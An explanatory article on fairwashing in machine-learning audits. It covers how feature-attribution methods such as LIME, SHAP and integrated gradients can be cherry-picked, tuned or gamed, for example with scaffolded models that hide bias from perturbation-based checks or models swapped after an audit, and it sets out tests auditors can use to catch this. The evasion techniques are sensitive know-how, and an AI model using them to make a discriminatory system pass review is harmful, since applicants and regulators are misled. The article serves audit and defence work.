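# Choosing and manipulating feature attributions to pass an audit: fairwashing and how auditors can check for it

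## Feature attribution, audits and fairwashing

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each input contributed to it. Banks and employers can use these scores to account for automated decisions about loans and jobs, and auditors can use them to check whether a model relies on something it must not use, such as an applicant's race or sex. But the scores depend on the method and its settings, and whoever picks the method often has a stake in the result. Fairwashing is the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

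*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a fictional loan refusal. Bob decides on loans with a model that takes three inputs: income, gender and years worked. When the model rejects Alice and she asks why, Bob generates several explanations and gives her only one, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more in income and two more years of work. An equally valid explanation is that the model would have accepted her if she had identified as male, with nothing else changed. Bob had even stated a preference for explanations that change few features, which favours the one he withheld. He told Alice nothing false, but she never learns that her gender counted against her, even after she gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan.

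A provider, such as Bob, supplies a model or its explanations and has an interest in the auditor's verdict. An auditor judges the model, sometimes with full access to it and sometimes with little more than the sentence Alice received.

### Models, features and attributions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers describing a person and returns a decision or a risk score. Each number is a feature, such as age, income or months in the current job. A sensitive feature is one the model must not rely on, and a proxy is a permitted feature that carries much of the same information, such as a postcode in a segregated city. Training on past cases determines the function, and the result is often so complicated that nobody can work out its rule by inspecting it, which is why it is commonly called a "black box".

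An attribution for one prediction is a second list of numbers, one for each feature's contribution. It is a local explanation because it covers only Alice's refusal, not how the model treats other people.

An invented scoring rule illustrates what attribution methods compute. A bank gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of income and 20 more points if they are male, and it lends to anyone who scores at least 50. A woman who earns €40,000 scores 40 and gets no loan. Anyone who reads this rule can see that it uses sex, but attribution methods are meant for models that nobody can read this way.

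### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the premise that a complicated model may behave almost linearly in the neighbourhood of a single input. The analyst makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts of it, such as words in a text or patches of an image. She runs the model on every copy and records the outputs. She then gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the weighted results. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. Formally, LIME picks the explanation

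$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ runs over the altered copies, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts of a copy are still present, and $g$ is a candidate linear model. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity and in practice caps the number of features in the explanation. For a patient whom a model classes as having flu, the output might be a list of three items, with sneezing and headache counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

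The analyst chooses the number of copies, the width $\sigma$ of the neighbourhood, the cap on features, and the random seed that determines which copies are drawn. If the model bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no straight-line fit that describes it well. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged this and suggested reporting how closely the fit matches the model on the copies.

### SHAP: dividing the prediction by the Shapley value

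The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players and the prediction as the payoff, and called the resulting family of methods SHAP. With $F$ for the set of all features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\bigr]$$

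Here $f_S(x)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula gives the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

$f_S$ is difficult to compute because most models cannot run on a record with gaps, so the analyst has to substitute something for each "absent" feature. Lundberg and Lee define $f_S$ as the average output over the values that the missing features take given the known ones. A common shortcut ignores the dependence between missing and known features. The analyst copies the missing values from a set of other people's records, the reference data, then runs the model on each completed record and averages the outputs. When every feature is absent, the result is the base value, which is the average prediction over the reference data. The SHAP scores add up exactly to the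 difference between the actual prediction and this base value.

For a linear rule, the formula simplifies to the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average, so we can calculate the attributions for the woman with €40,000 by hand. Suppose half the applicants are men, and women earn €42,000 on average while men earn €48,000.

| Reference data | Base value | Score for income | Score for sex |
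|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 55 | −5 | −10 |
| Women only | 42 | −2 | 0 |

When she was compared with the average applicant, sex counted against her twice as much as income did. When she was compared with the average woman, sex contributed nothing, because everyone in the reference group was also a woman. Both rows are correct Shapley calculations for the same rule and the same person. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example with the same structure, in which switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another.

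Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three desirable properties: the scores sum to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Providers can cite this as a reason to trust SHAP. But the proof holds for a given way of filling in absent features, so it doesn't show which row of the table the bank should report.

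Sampling adds further variation. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, does this with LIME's regression and a different set of weights. Two runs with different random seeds can then identify different features as important, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) illustrate with credit scoring in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. The completed records may also be unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with another applicant's thirty years of employment. LIME's altered copies have the same defect. A model may behave differently on such off-distribution inputs than on real people's records.

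### Gradient methods

Neural networks allow a more direct calculation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives the attribution known as gradient times input. This takes little compute but can mislead in two ways. First, the attribution depends on how the data is coded. If the bank's file records women as 0 and men as 1, the woman's sex gets an attribution of 20 × 0 = 0 under the invented rule. If the file instead records women as 1 and men as 0, and the rule adds 20 points for everybody and then subtracts 20 from women, every decision stays the same but the attribution becomes −20.

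The other concerns flat regions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, although the input is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

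$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness, and 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the integral. A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of baseline can change a feature's score. For the woman with €40,000, sex gets a score of −20 with a male baseline and zero with a female one.

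Even with an agreed baseline, two methods applied honestly can give different scores. Sundararajan and his co-authors take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with both features at 0 in the baseline and with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$ in the input. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where $x_1$ is always smaller, so it attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The Shapley calculation changes the features one at a time, in both orders, and averages the results. Whichever feature changes second produces the whole change, so each gets one half. If $x_2$ were the sensitive feature, a provider could correctly report its score as either zero or one half. Sundararajan and his co-authors called the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms.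 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims, and it proves uniqueness under other sets of axioms, so the choice of method still depends on which axioms one accepts.

Attribution methods also differ in the access they need. LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP need only the model's answers to queries, while gradient methods need access to its internal workings. An auditor without that access has to trust the provider's figures for gradient methods.

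### Counterfactuals and surrogates

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision, as both of Bob's sentences do. Software searches for a nearby input that gets a different decision, where "nearby" may mean few changed features, small changes, or changes that yield a realistic person. Many inputs usually qualify. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual in a standard German credit dataset with 20 features.

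A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, trained to imitate the black box and offered as its explanation. LIME fits one around a single case, while a global surrogate covers the whole population. The usual measure of quality is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the black box give the same answer. If a surrogate has 90% fidelity, it disagrees with the black box for one person in ten, and an auditor can't tell from the fidelity figure alone which people those are.

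### Fairwashing, and whose interest the explanation serves

The word "fairwashing" comes from Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, who define it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They picture a company that fears an audit of its model and shows the auditor a surrogate that imitates the model closely but treats groups more evenly. Their yardstick for unfairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

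$$\bigl|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\bigr|$$

where $\hat y=1$ is a favourable decision and $s$ marks the group. By their criterion a surrogate achieves fairwashing when its fidelity is high and its gap is well below that of the black box. Later authors have stretched the term. *Fair Enough?* (2023) extends it to techniques for making models fair, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) applies it to manipulated fairness audits in general. In every version the false perception is the essential part. A flattering explanation of a fair model is not fairwashing, whereas a perfectly true sentence, like the one Bob gave Alice, can be.

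Whether it is harmful to have many possible explanations for the same decision depends on the relationship between the parties. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. Debugging is cooperative because the developer wants to find the flaw. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. If a second method gives a different answer, the developer has something else to investigate. Explaining a refused loan is adversarial because the bank can expect the customer to use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has a strong incentive to supply one that she cannot use.

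Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that explanations produced after the fact are unfit for any adversarial setting. They argue that a complicated function has no unique true reason for its output, only various defensible summaries, so a provider can select the convenient one and nobody can show that another was correct. The argument is strongest where the provider makes all the choices, as Bob did, and somewhat weaker if a regulator or the auditor makes them. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, propose such a remedy: agreed standards for which method to use where, independent auditors and, in the short term, a duty to disclose the method and its settings. They concede that disclosure would leave some room for manipulation. They also note that several explanations can help a loan applicant, provided that she receives all of them.

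### Three routes to a misleading explanation

The easiest way to fairwash is to choose among honest explanations. Goethals and her co-authors describe how a provider can switch to another method, change the settings, or rerun a method that has a random element until it gives a convenient answer. DiCE, a tool for generating counterfactuals, lets the user list the features that an explanation may mention, so a bank that removes sex from the list will never produce a counterfactual that reveals sex discrimination. None of this changes the model, so even a provider with no right to modify it can do this, and the reported explanation remains technically correct. An auditor can therefore reproduce that explanation and still learn little. She needs to measure how much the results vary across reasonable methods and settings to find out what else the provider could have reported. She also needs the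 explanation specification (the model, method, settings, reference data, random seeds and selection rule) to be fixed before anyone has seen a result.

A fixed specification does not protect against a provider who alters the model. LIME and SHAP send the model many artificial inputs, so a provider can build a scaffolded model that is biased on real inputs and harmless on artificial ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a replication of this attack. Altered versions of a discriminatory model kept making similar predictions by the same discriminatory procedure, while SHAP and LIME showed the sensitive feature as unimportant. The explanation method was standard and honestly run, but the model had been built to deceive it. Auditors can test for this manipulation, above all by comparing the model's behaviour on real records with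 its behaviour on the artificial ones.

A company can also change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, analyse a company that passes with one model and deploys another that agrees with it only on the records the auditor inspected. The company can widen the demographic parity gap by at least $(N-B)/s_{\max}$, where $N$ is the number of people whose decisions it could flip to widen the gap, $B$ is the number of records the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. With two groups of 1,000, 1,000 such people and 200 checks, that is 0.8, where the largest possible gap is 1. The bound assumes that the company can fit any pattern of decisions, and ordinary models fell short of it in their experiments. Still, an auditor has reason to verify that the deployed model is the one she examined.

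The remaining route is for the provider to leave the model and the standard methods unchanged and give the auditor misleading material about them. This may be a surrogate of the kind that Aïvodji and his co-authors describe. Martens and his co-authors mention one that attributes a refusal to low income when income has no effect on the model's output. The material may also be a sample of decisions picked so that the groups look equal. Reference data can mislead in the same way if the provider supplies them. Using only women as the reference group is defensible if the bank declares it, but deceptive if the bank presents them as the full pool of applicants. The auditor can check the material against data the provider did not select, by testing the surrogate's fidelity on her own records, group by group, and by drawing her own sample of decisions.

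An auditor who can query the model has a further check that applies to all of these routes. She can submit the same application twice with only the sex changed, or compute the demographic parity gap on her own records, and the provider's choice of explanation doesn't affect the result. Bordt and colleagues call the provider's explanations useless once an auditor has this access, but they leave open how much of what matters legally she can establish through queries alone.

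## Deciding what would count as using a sensitive feature

The question "does the model use race?" can refer to three claims. Direct use means that changing only the recorded race changes the output. Proxy use means that the model relies on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode. Unequal outcomes means that groups receive favourable decisions at different rates, whatever the reason. An auditor can test for direct use by submitting an application twice with only the race changed, and for unequal outcomes by comparing groups' acceptance rates, but a model can pass either test and fail the other. A provider can truthfully deny one claim while another is true, so the auditor has to decide which one she is investigating.

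### How the three claims come apart

Suppose that a sensitive feature $A$ and a postcode $Z$ are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that they agree for 90% of people. The table compares three lending rules under these assumptions.

| Rule | Effect of changing only $A$ | Acceptance rate when $A=1$ | Acceptance rate when $A=0$ | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if $Z=1$ | None | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
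| Accept if $A=1$ | Reverses every decision | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Accept if $A=Z$ | Reverses every decision | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The postcode rule amounts to redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole districts. It doesn't take $A$ as an input, so deleting $A$ from the bank's files would change no decisions, yet one group gets nine times as many loans as the other. The rule $A=Z$ accepts people who live where most of their group lives. It accepts both groups at the same rate, although every decision depends on $A$. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a less artificial version, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, and the two biases cancel in the totals.

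The test for direct use changes only the race field in the program's input. A real person of another race might also live elsewhere and earn a different income, but the test leaves those fields alone. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate a person's true features from the values fed into the algorithm so that the auditor needs no theory of how race affects people's lives. If the model has no race field, there is nothing to change, and the provider can rule out direct use without any test.

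Proxy use is harder to establish. The auditor can check how well the permitted features predict race and whether the output depends on them, but finding both does not prove that anything is wrong. Income, for example, may differ between groups and also predict repayment. She therefore has to decide which features are legitimate grounds for a decision, then test whether the output still depends on group membership among people who are similar on those features. Ferrara proposes a method for rankings that removes whatever the legitimate features explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the remaining association between the two. It needs the input features, the protected attribute and the final ranking, but no access to the scoring function.

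Measuring unequal outcomes requires only the decisions and each person's group. The main danger is a small sample, because in a group of ten, a single decision changes the acceptance rate by ten percentage points. Ferrara warns that standard metrics often flag small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, because of noise alone.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

None of these tests needs a feature attribution. The provider may nevertheless offer a SHAP score for the sensitive feature as evidence, and its meaning depends on how the software fills in absent features. Marginal SHAP, the common shortcut, draws them from the reference data independently of the known features. Conditional SHAP, which is how Lundberg and Lee defined the method, draws them from people who share the known values. If $x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent features, the two versions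 are

$$f_S^{\text{marginal}}(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad f_S^{\text{conditional}}(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Much of the literature calls them "interventional" and "observational" SHAP respectively.

Take a person with $A=1$ and $Z=1$, and a model that simply outputs $Z$. With nothing known, the average output is 0.5. Marginal SHAP leaves it at 0.5 when it reveals $A$, because it still draws the postcode from the whole town. Conditional SHAP raises it to 0.9, because 90% of people with $A=1$ have $Z=1$. Revealing $Z$ takes the output to 1 in both versions. A feature's score is the average of its effect when revealed first and its effect when revealed second, so the conditional scores are

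$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.2,\qquad \phi_Z=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.3$$

The same steps give the rest of the table.

| | Model outputs $Z$: marginal | Model outputs $Z$: conditional | Model outputs $A$: marginal | Model outputs $A$: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $A$ known | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $Z$ known | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
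| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score for $A$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score for $Z$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

A provider can use either method without lying, and can defend the choice. If its model outputs $Z$, it can report the marginal score of 0 and point out that the program never reads the sensitive feature. If its model outputs $A$, it can report the conditional scores, which lower the sensitive feature's share from 0.5 to 0.3 and assign 0.2 to a postcode that the model ignores. Conditional SHAP also separates the two models poorly. It gives the sensitive feature 0.2 when the model never reads it and 0.3 when the model reads nothing else. Janzing and colleagues work through the case where the two features always agree, in which conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, whichever one the model reads.

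Both versions of SHAP do worse on the rule that accepts people when $A=Z$. Each gives $A$ a score of only 0.05 for this person, although changing $A$ alone would turn her acceptance into a refusal. The rule accepts 90% of people, so her output of 1 is only 0.1 above the average, and SHAP divides that 0.1 between $A$ and $Z$.

### The many Shapley values

The proof that the Shapley value is unique assumes that a way of treating absent features has already been chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the variety of possible treatments makes the proof meaningless as a justification for any one method. They compare conditional SHAP with two alternatives that use a baseline, an input whose values stand in for absent features. Baseline Shapley uses a single baseline, while random baseline Shapley averages the scores over many. Random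 baseline Shapley is the same as marginal SHAP when the baselines come from the reference data, and it gives the same scores as conditional SHAP when the features are independent.

Sundararajan and Najmi's main criticism of conditional SHAP, which matters for fairness audits, is that it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. In one example the model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$. One person has $x=5$ and $y=5$, while everyone else has $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2. Her output of 25 is 22.5 above the average, and conditional SHAP assigns half of that difference, 11.25, to each feature. It gives credit to $x$ because nobody else has $x=5$, so knowing her $x$ is enough to identify her and therefore her $y$. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an analyst could wrongly conclude from such a score that a model is sensitive to a feature it was required to ignore.

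The same effect appeared in a linear model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave non-zero scores to the other seven, including sex. The scores also change if a little random noise makes every value in the data unique. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so all ten features get the same score. Analysts can avoid this by treating similar values as equal, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

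Baseline Shapley always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms. But someone still has to choose the baseline. For a refused loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches her on features she cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation focuses on what she can do. That is sensible for advising her, but in a discrimination audit the same baseline would also match her on sex, so sex would score zero even if the model used it, as happened with the women-only reference data in the bank example.

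The choice of which features to list can also change the result of an audit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a sensitive feature and a permitted one that matches it perfectly. Under conditional SHAP, two fairness audits of the same function give different results depending on whether the analyst counts the duplicate as a separate feature. In the invented town, a model that outputs $A$ gives $A$ a score of 0.5 when $A$ is the only feature on the list. Adding one perfect copy of $A$ to the list lowers the score to 0.25, and adding two lowers it to about 0.17. An auditor who receives a low conditional score should therefore ask which other features the attribution was split between.

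Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use causal knowledge to reveal causes before their effects. If group membership influences where people live, $A$ comes before $Z$. For the model that outputs $Z$, this ordering gives $A$ a score of 0.4 and $Z$ a score of 0.1. The sensitive feature has now received scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for the same person, model and data. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior causal knowledge a serious limitation, since the scores change with how much the analyst claims to know.

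### Which version suits a fairness question

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is better in general. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" because it credits only features the program uses, and conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it spreads credit among correlated features. They recommend the marginal version for explaining a bank's decisions. In a test on a large set of peer-to-peer loans, they ranked each applicant's features by one version or the other, then set the features to their average values in that order. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was almost certain to favor the marginal ranking. Their model was a logistic regression, for which a feature's marginal score is by definition the effect of moving that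 feature to its average.

Janzing and colleagues reach the same recommendation from a causal argument. A program's inputs cause its output, so the way to find an input's effect is to set it by hand and leave the other inputs with their usual distribution. Marginal SHAP does this. Conditional SHAP also lets the distribution of the other inputs shift, as though changing one field in an applicant's file changed other facts about the applicant.

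One argument for conditional SHAP is that marginal SHAP creates unrealistic artificial records. When marginal SHAP reveals $A=1$ in the invented town, half the records it generates have $Z=0$, although only a tenth of real people with $A=1$ do. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that with many correlated features, most of the artificial records may be impossible, and a model's output on them has little practical relevance. These are also the records on which a scaffolded model can behave harmlessly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland defend the conditional version for risk management on similar grounds. The dispute is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version "standard", while Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, whose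 theorem comes below, describe the marginal one as the most common in practice.

Marginal SHAP is clearly the better of the two for detecting direct use. Apart from sampling error, a non-zero score proves that the model uses the feature, because a feature it doesn't use always gets zero. A zero score is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, since positive and negative effects can cancel.

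Conditional SHAP has an advantage for detecting proxy use, because it can give a score to a feature that the model doesn't take as input. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP also gave a score to body mass index, which was not an input but correlates with the features that were. It could similarly reveal a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that the provider has removed, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies. The score doesn't show whether the dependence is acceptable, since every number in the table would stay the same if $Z$ recorded a high or low income instead of a postcode.

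Ferrara uses SHAP differently, to look for unequal treatment across a whole population. A second model, the "inspector", predicts people's group from the attributions of all the features together. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the audited model treats the groups differently. This test can catch biases that cancel out in the acceptance rates, but it is strict. If men earn more on average and income counts towards a loan, the income attributions alone will help the inspector to tell men from women.

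Neither version's score for the sensitive feature can replace acceptance rates as a test for unequal outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that a zero score establishes demographic parity for a linear model with independent features, then gives a counterexample with dependent ones. A feature $X_1$ takes the values 1, −1, 2 and −2 with equal chance, and the protected feature is its square, so it is either 1 or 4. If the model outputs $X_1$, its average output is zero in both groups, so even conditional SHAP gives the protected feature a score of zero for everybody. Yet a bank that accepts applicants with outputs above 1.5 would accept half of one group and nobody from the other.

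An analyst can instead apply the Shapley formula to the gap between groups. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) constructs scores that add up to the difference in average output between two groups. If necessary, the comparison can be limited to people who share certain permitted characteristics. These scores can help locate the source of a gap, but the auditor still has to measure the gap first.

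### What complete and linear attributions cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on what a user can learn from attributions alone about how a model's output would respond if one feature of a particular input changed within some range. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value. Linear, in their sense, means that when a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Marginal SHAP and, under mild smoothness conditions, integrated gradients have both properties.

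The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than the range in question, and some of the reference data lies in the part of the interval outside that range. Second, the provider's type of model can combine any behaviour under test near the input with piecewise linear behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

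Now let the user try to tell two behaviours apart, for example "the output ignores this feature" and "the output depends on it". Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the dependence when it exists, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of clearing the model when it does not. For every rule that relies only on the attributions,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and a rule that always gives a positive result has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem implies that no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee a better combination than such guesses.

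The proof relies on the base value being an average, as an invented example shows. Two models score people on income alone, and both give 50 points to an applicant who earns €40,000. Between €35,000 and €45,000, one model adds a point for each extra €1,000 and the other subtracts one. The reference data contain three people, with incomes of €38,000, €42,000 and €60,000. The first two score 48 and 52 under one model, and 52 and 48 under the other. If both models give 20 points at €60,000, both averages are 40, and the applicant's income gets an attribution of +10 under both models. Yet a small raise would help her under one model and hurt her under the other. Changing the score at €60,000 can produce any attribution while leaving the model's scores near €40,000 the same.

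Any summary loses information, so some pair of different models must share the same attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that their theorem is stronger, because for any difference the user wants to detect, there are models that differ in exactly that way and have the same score. They concede that, despite the theorem, real training may never produce such models, so they tested attribution methods on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding features the output was sensitive to. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably.

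The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the standard methods recover correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work. The theorem also concerns attributions for one input at a time, so it does not directly cover Ferrara's inspector, which compares attributions across many people.

The assumption of a continuous feature leaves out many sensitive features, because a bank's file may record sex or race with only two values. But the failure can occur there too. Suppose that in the invented town having $A=1$ adds 9 points to an applicant's score in postcode 1, subtracts 11 in postcode 0, and nothing else counts. For the person with $A=1$ and $Z=1$, marginal SHAP gives

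$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(-1-3.5)+\tfrac12(9-4.5)=0$$

although changing $A$ alone would cost her all 9 points. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature and a non-zero score to an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. "Relevant" has a technical meaning in this work: a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and contains no superfluous conditions. Someone who defends SHAP can reply that its scores were meant to divide up a deviation from the average and never to satisfy this definition. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it concedes that the scores do not answer the auditor's question.

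Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. For ten continuous features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect the model's dependence on them more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. For a sex field with two values, two queries are enough to check whether the model uses the field directly for one applicant.

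### Writing the claim down

Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that users should define their task concretely before they choose a method. For an auditor, this means writing down a claim that could be proved false. The claim should name the exact version of the model, because two versions can be almost equally accurate while one relies on race and the other on a postcode. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that under strong correlation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so an auditor may learn little about this year's model from a ranking of last year's. The claim should also specify which people it covers, which output it concerns, and how large an effect would count as using the feature.

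An auditor checking the bank's model for direct use might write, "In version 4 of the model, changing only the recorded sex reverses the decision for at least 1% of last year's applicants." For unequal outcomes, she might write that version 4's acceptance rate was at least five percentage points lower for women than for men. A claim about proxy use must also list the features to hold equal, such as "Among applicants with the same income, debts and repayment history, version 4 still gives different average scores to different racial groups." The provider is likely to contest that list, because by including a feature the auditor agrees to accept differences between the groups in that feature. Once she has settled the wording of a claim, she can check whether a different attribution score from the provider would have changed her verdict on it.

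## Measuring how much the choice of method can change the answer

An auditor can run several attribution methods on the same prediction and compare the results to see what else the provider could have reported. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods this way in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, after asking 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. These interviewees came from the explainable-AI groups and mailing lists of three American companies and worked with these methods daily, so the figures may not hold for data scientists in general.

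Most interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, and they typically looked at the top five or ten. Nineteen also checked the sign of each top feature's score, 18 checked the order of the top features, and 16 compared particular features, such as salary and credit score. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought it pointless to compare raw scores across methods, because the scores measure different things.

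### Agreement measures and the rank of the sensitive feature

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_a(k)$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores under method $a$, ignoring signs, and let $r_a(i)$ be the rank of feature $i$. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common:

$$\text{FA}(a,b,k)=\frac{|T_a(k)\cap T_b(k)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position in both lists:

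$$\text{RA}(a,b,k)=\frac{|\{i\in T_a(k)\cap T_b(k):\ r_a(i)=r_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement requires the same sign instead of the same position, and signed rank agreement requires both. The last two measures compare the order of features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

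In an invented example, a bank's model with six features refuses a woman's application, and the auditor ranks the features with three methods.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Income | Income | Sex |
| Second | Debts | Debts | Income |
| Third | Sex | Savings | Debts |
| Rank of sex | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The top-three lists agree as follows.

| Pair | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
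|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if less than 75% of the features agree. The average feature agreement of 0.78 is above that threshold, but a bank that wants to hide the role of sex can still report method B, whose top three features leave it out. The average doesn't reflect this because it gives a swap between savings and sex the same weight as any other swap. Low feature agreement can also be a false alarm. If two methods both rank sex first but share no other top-three feature, their agreement is only 0.33, although they agree on the one point the auditor is investigating.

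The auditor should record the rank and sign of the sensitive feature under each method and look at the extremes. In the example, sex ranks anywhere from first to fifth. The bank will send its customer one explanation, not the average of three, so the range shows what the customer could have received.

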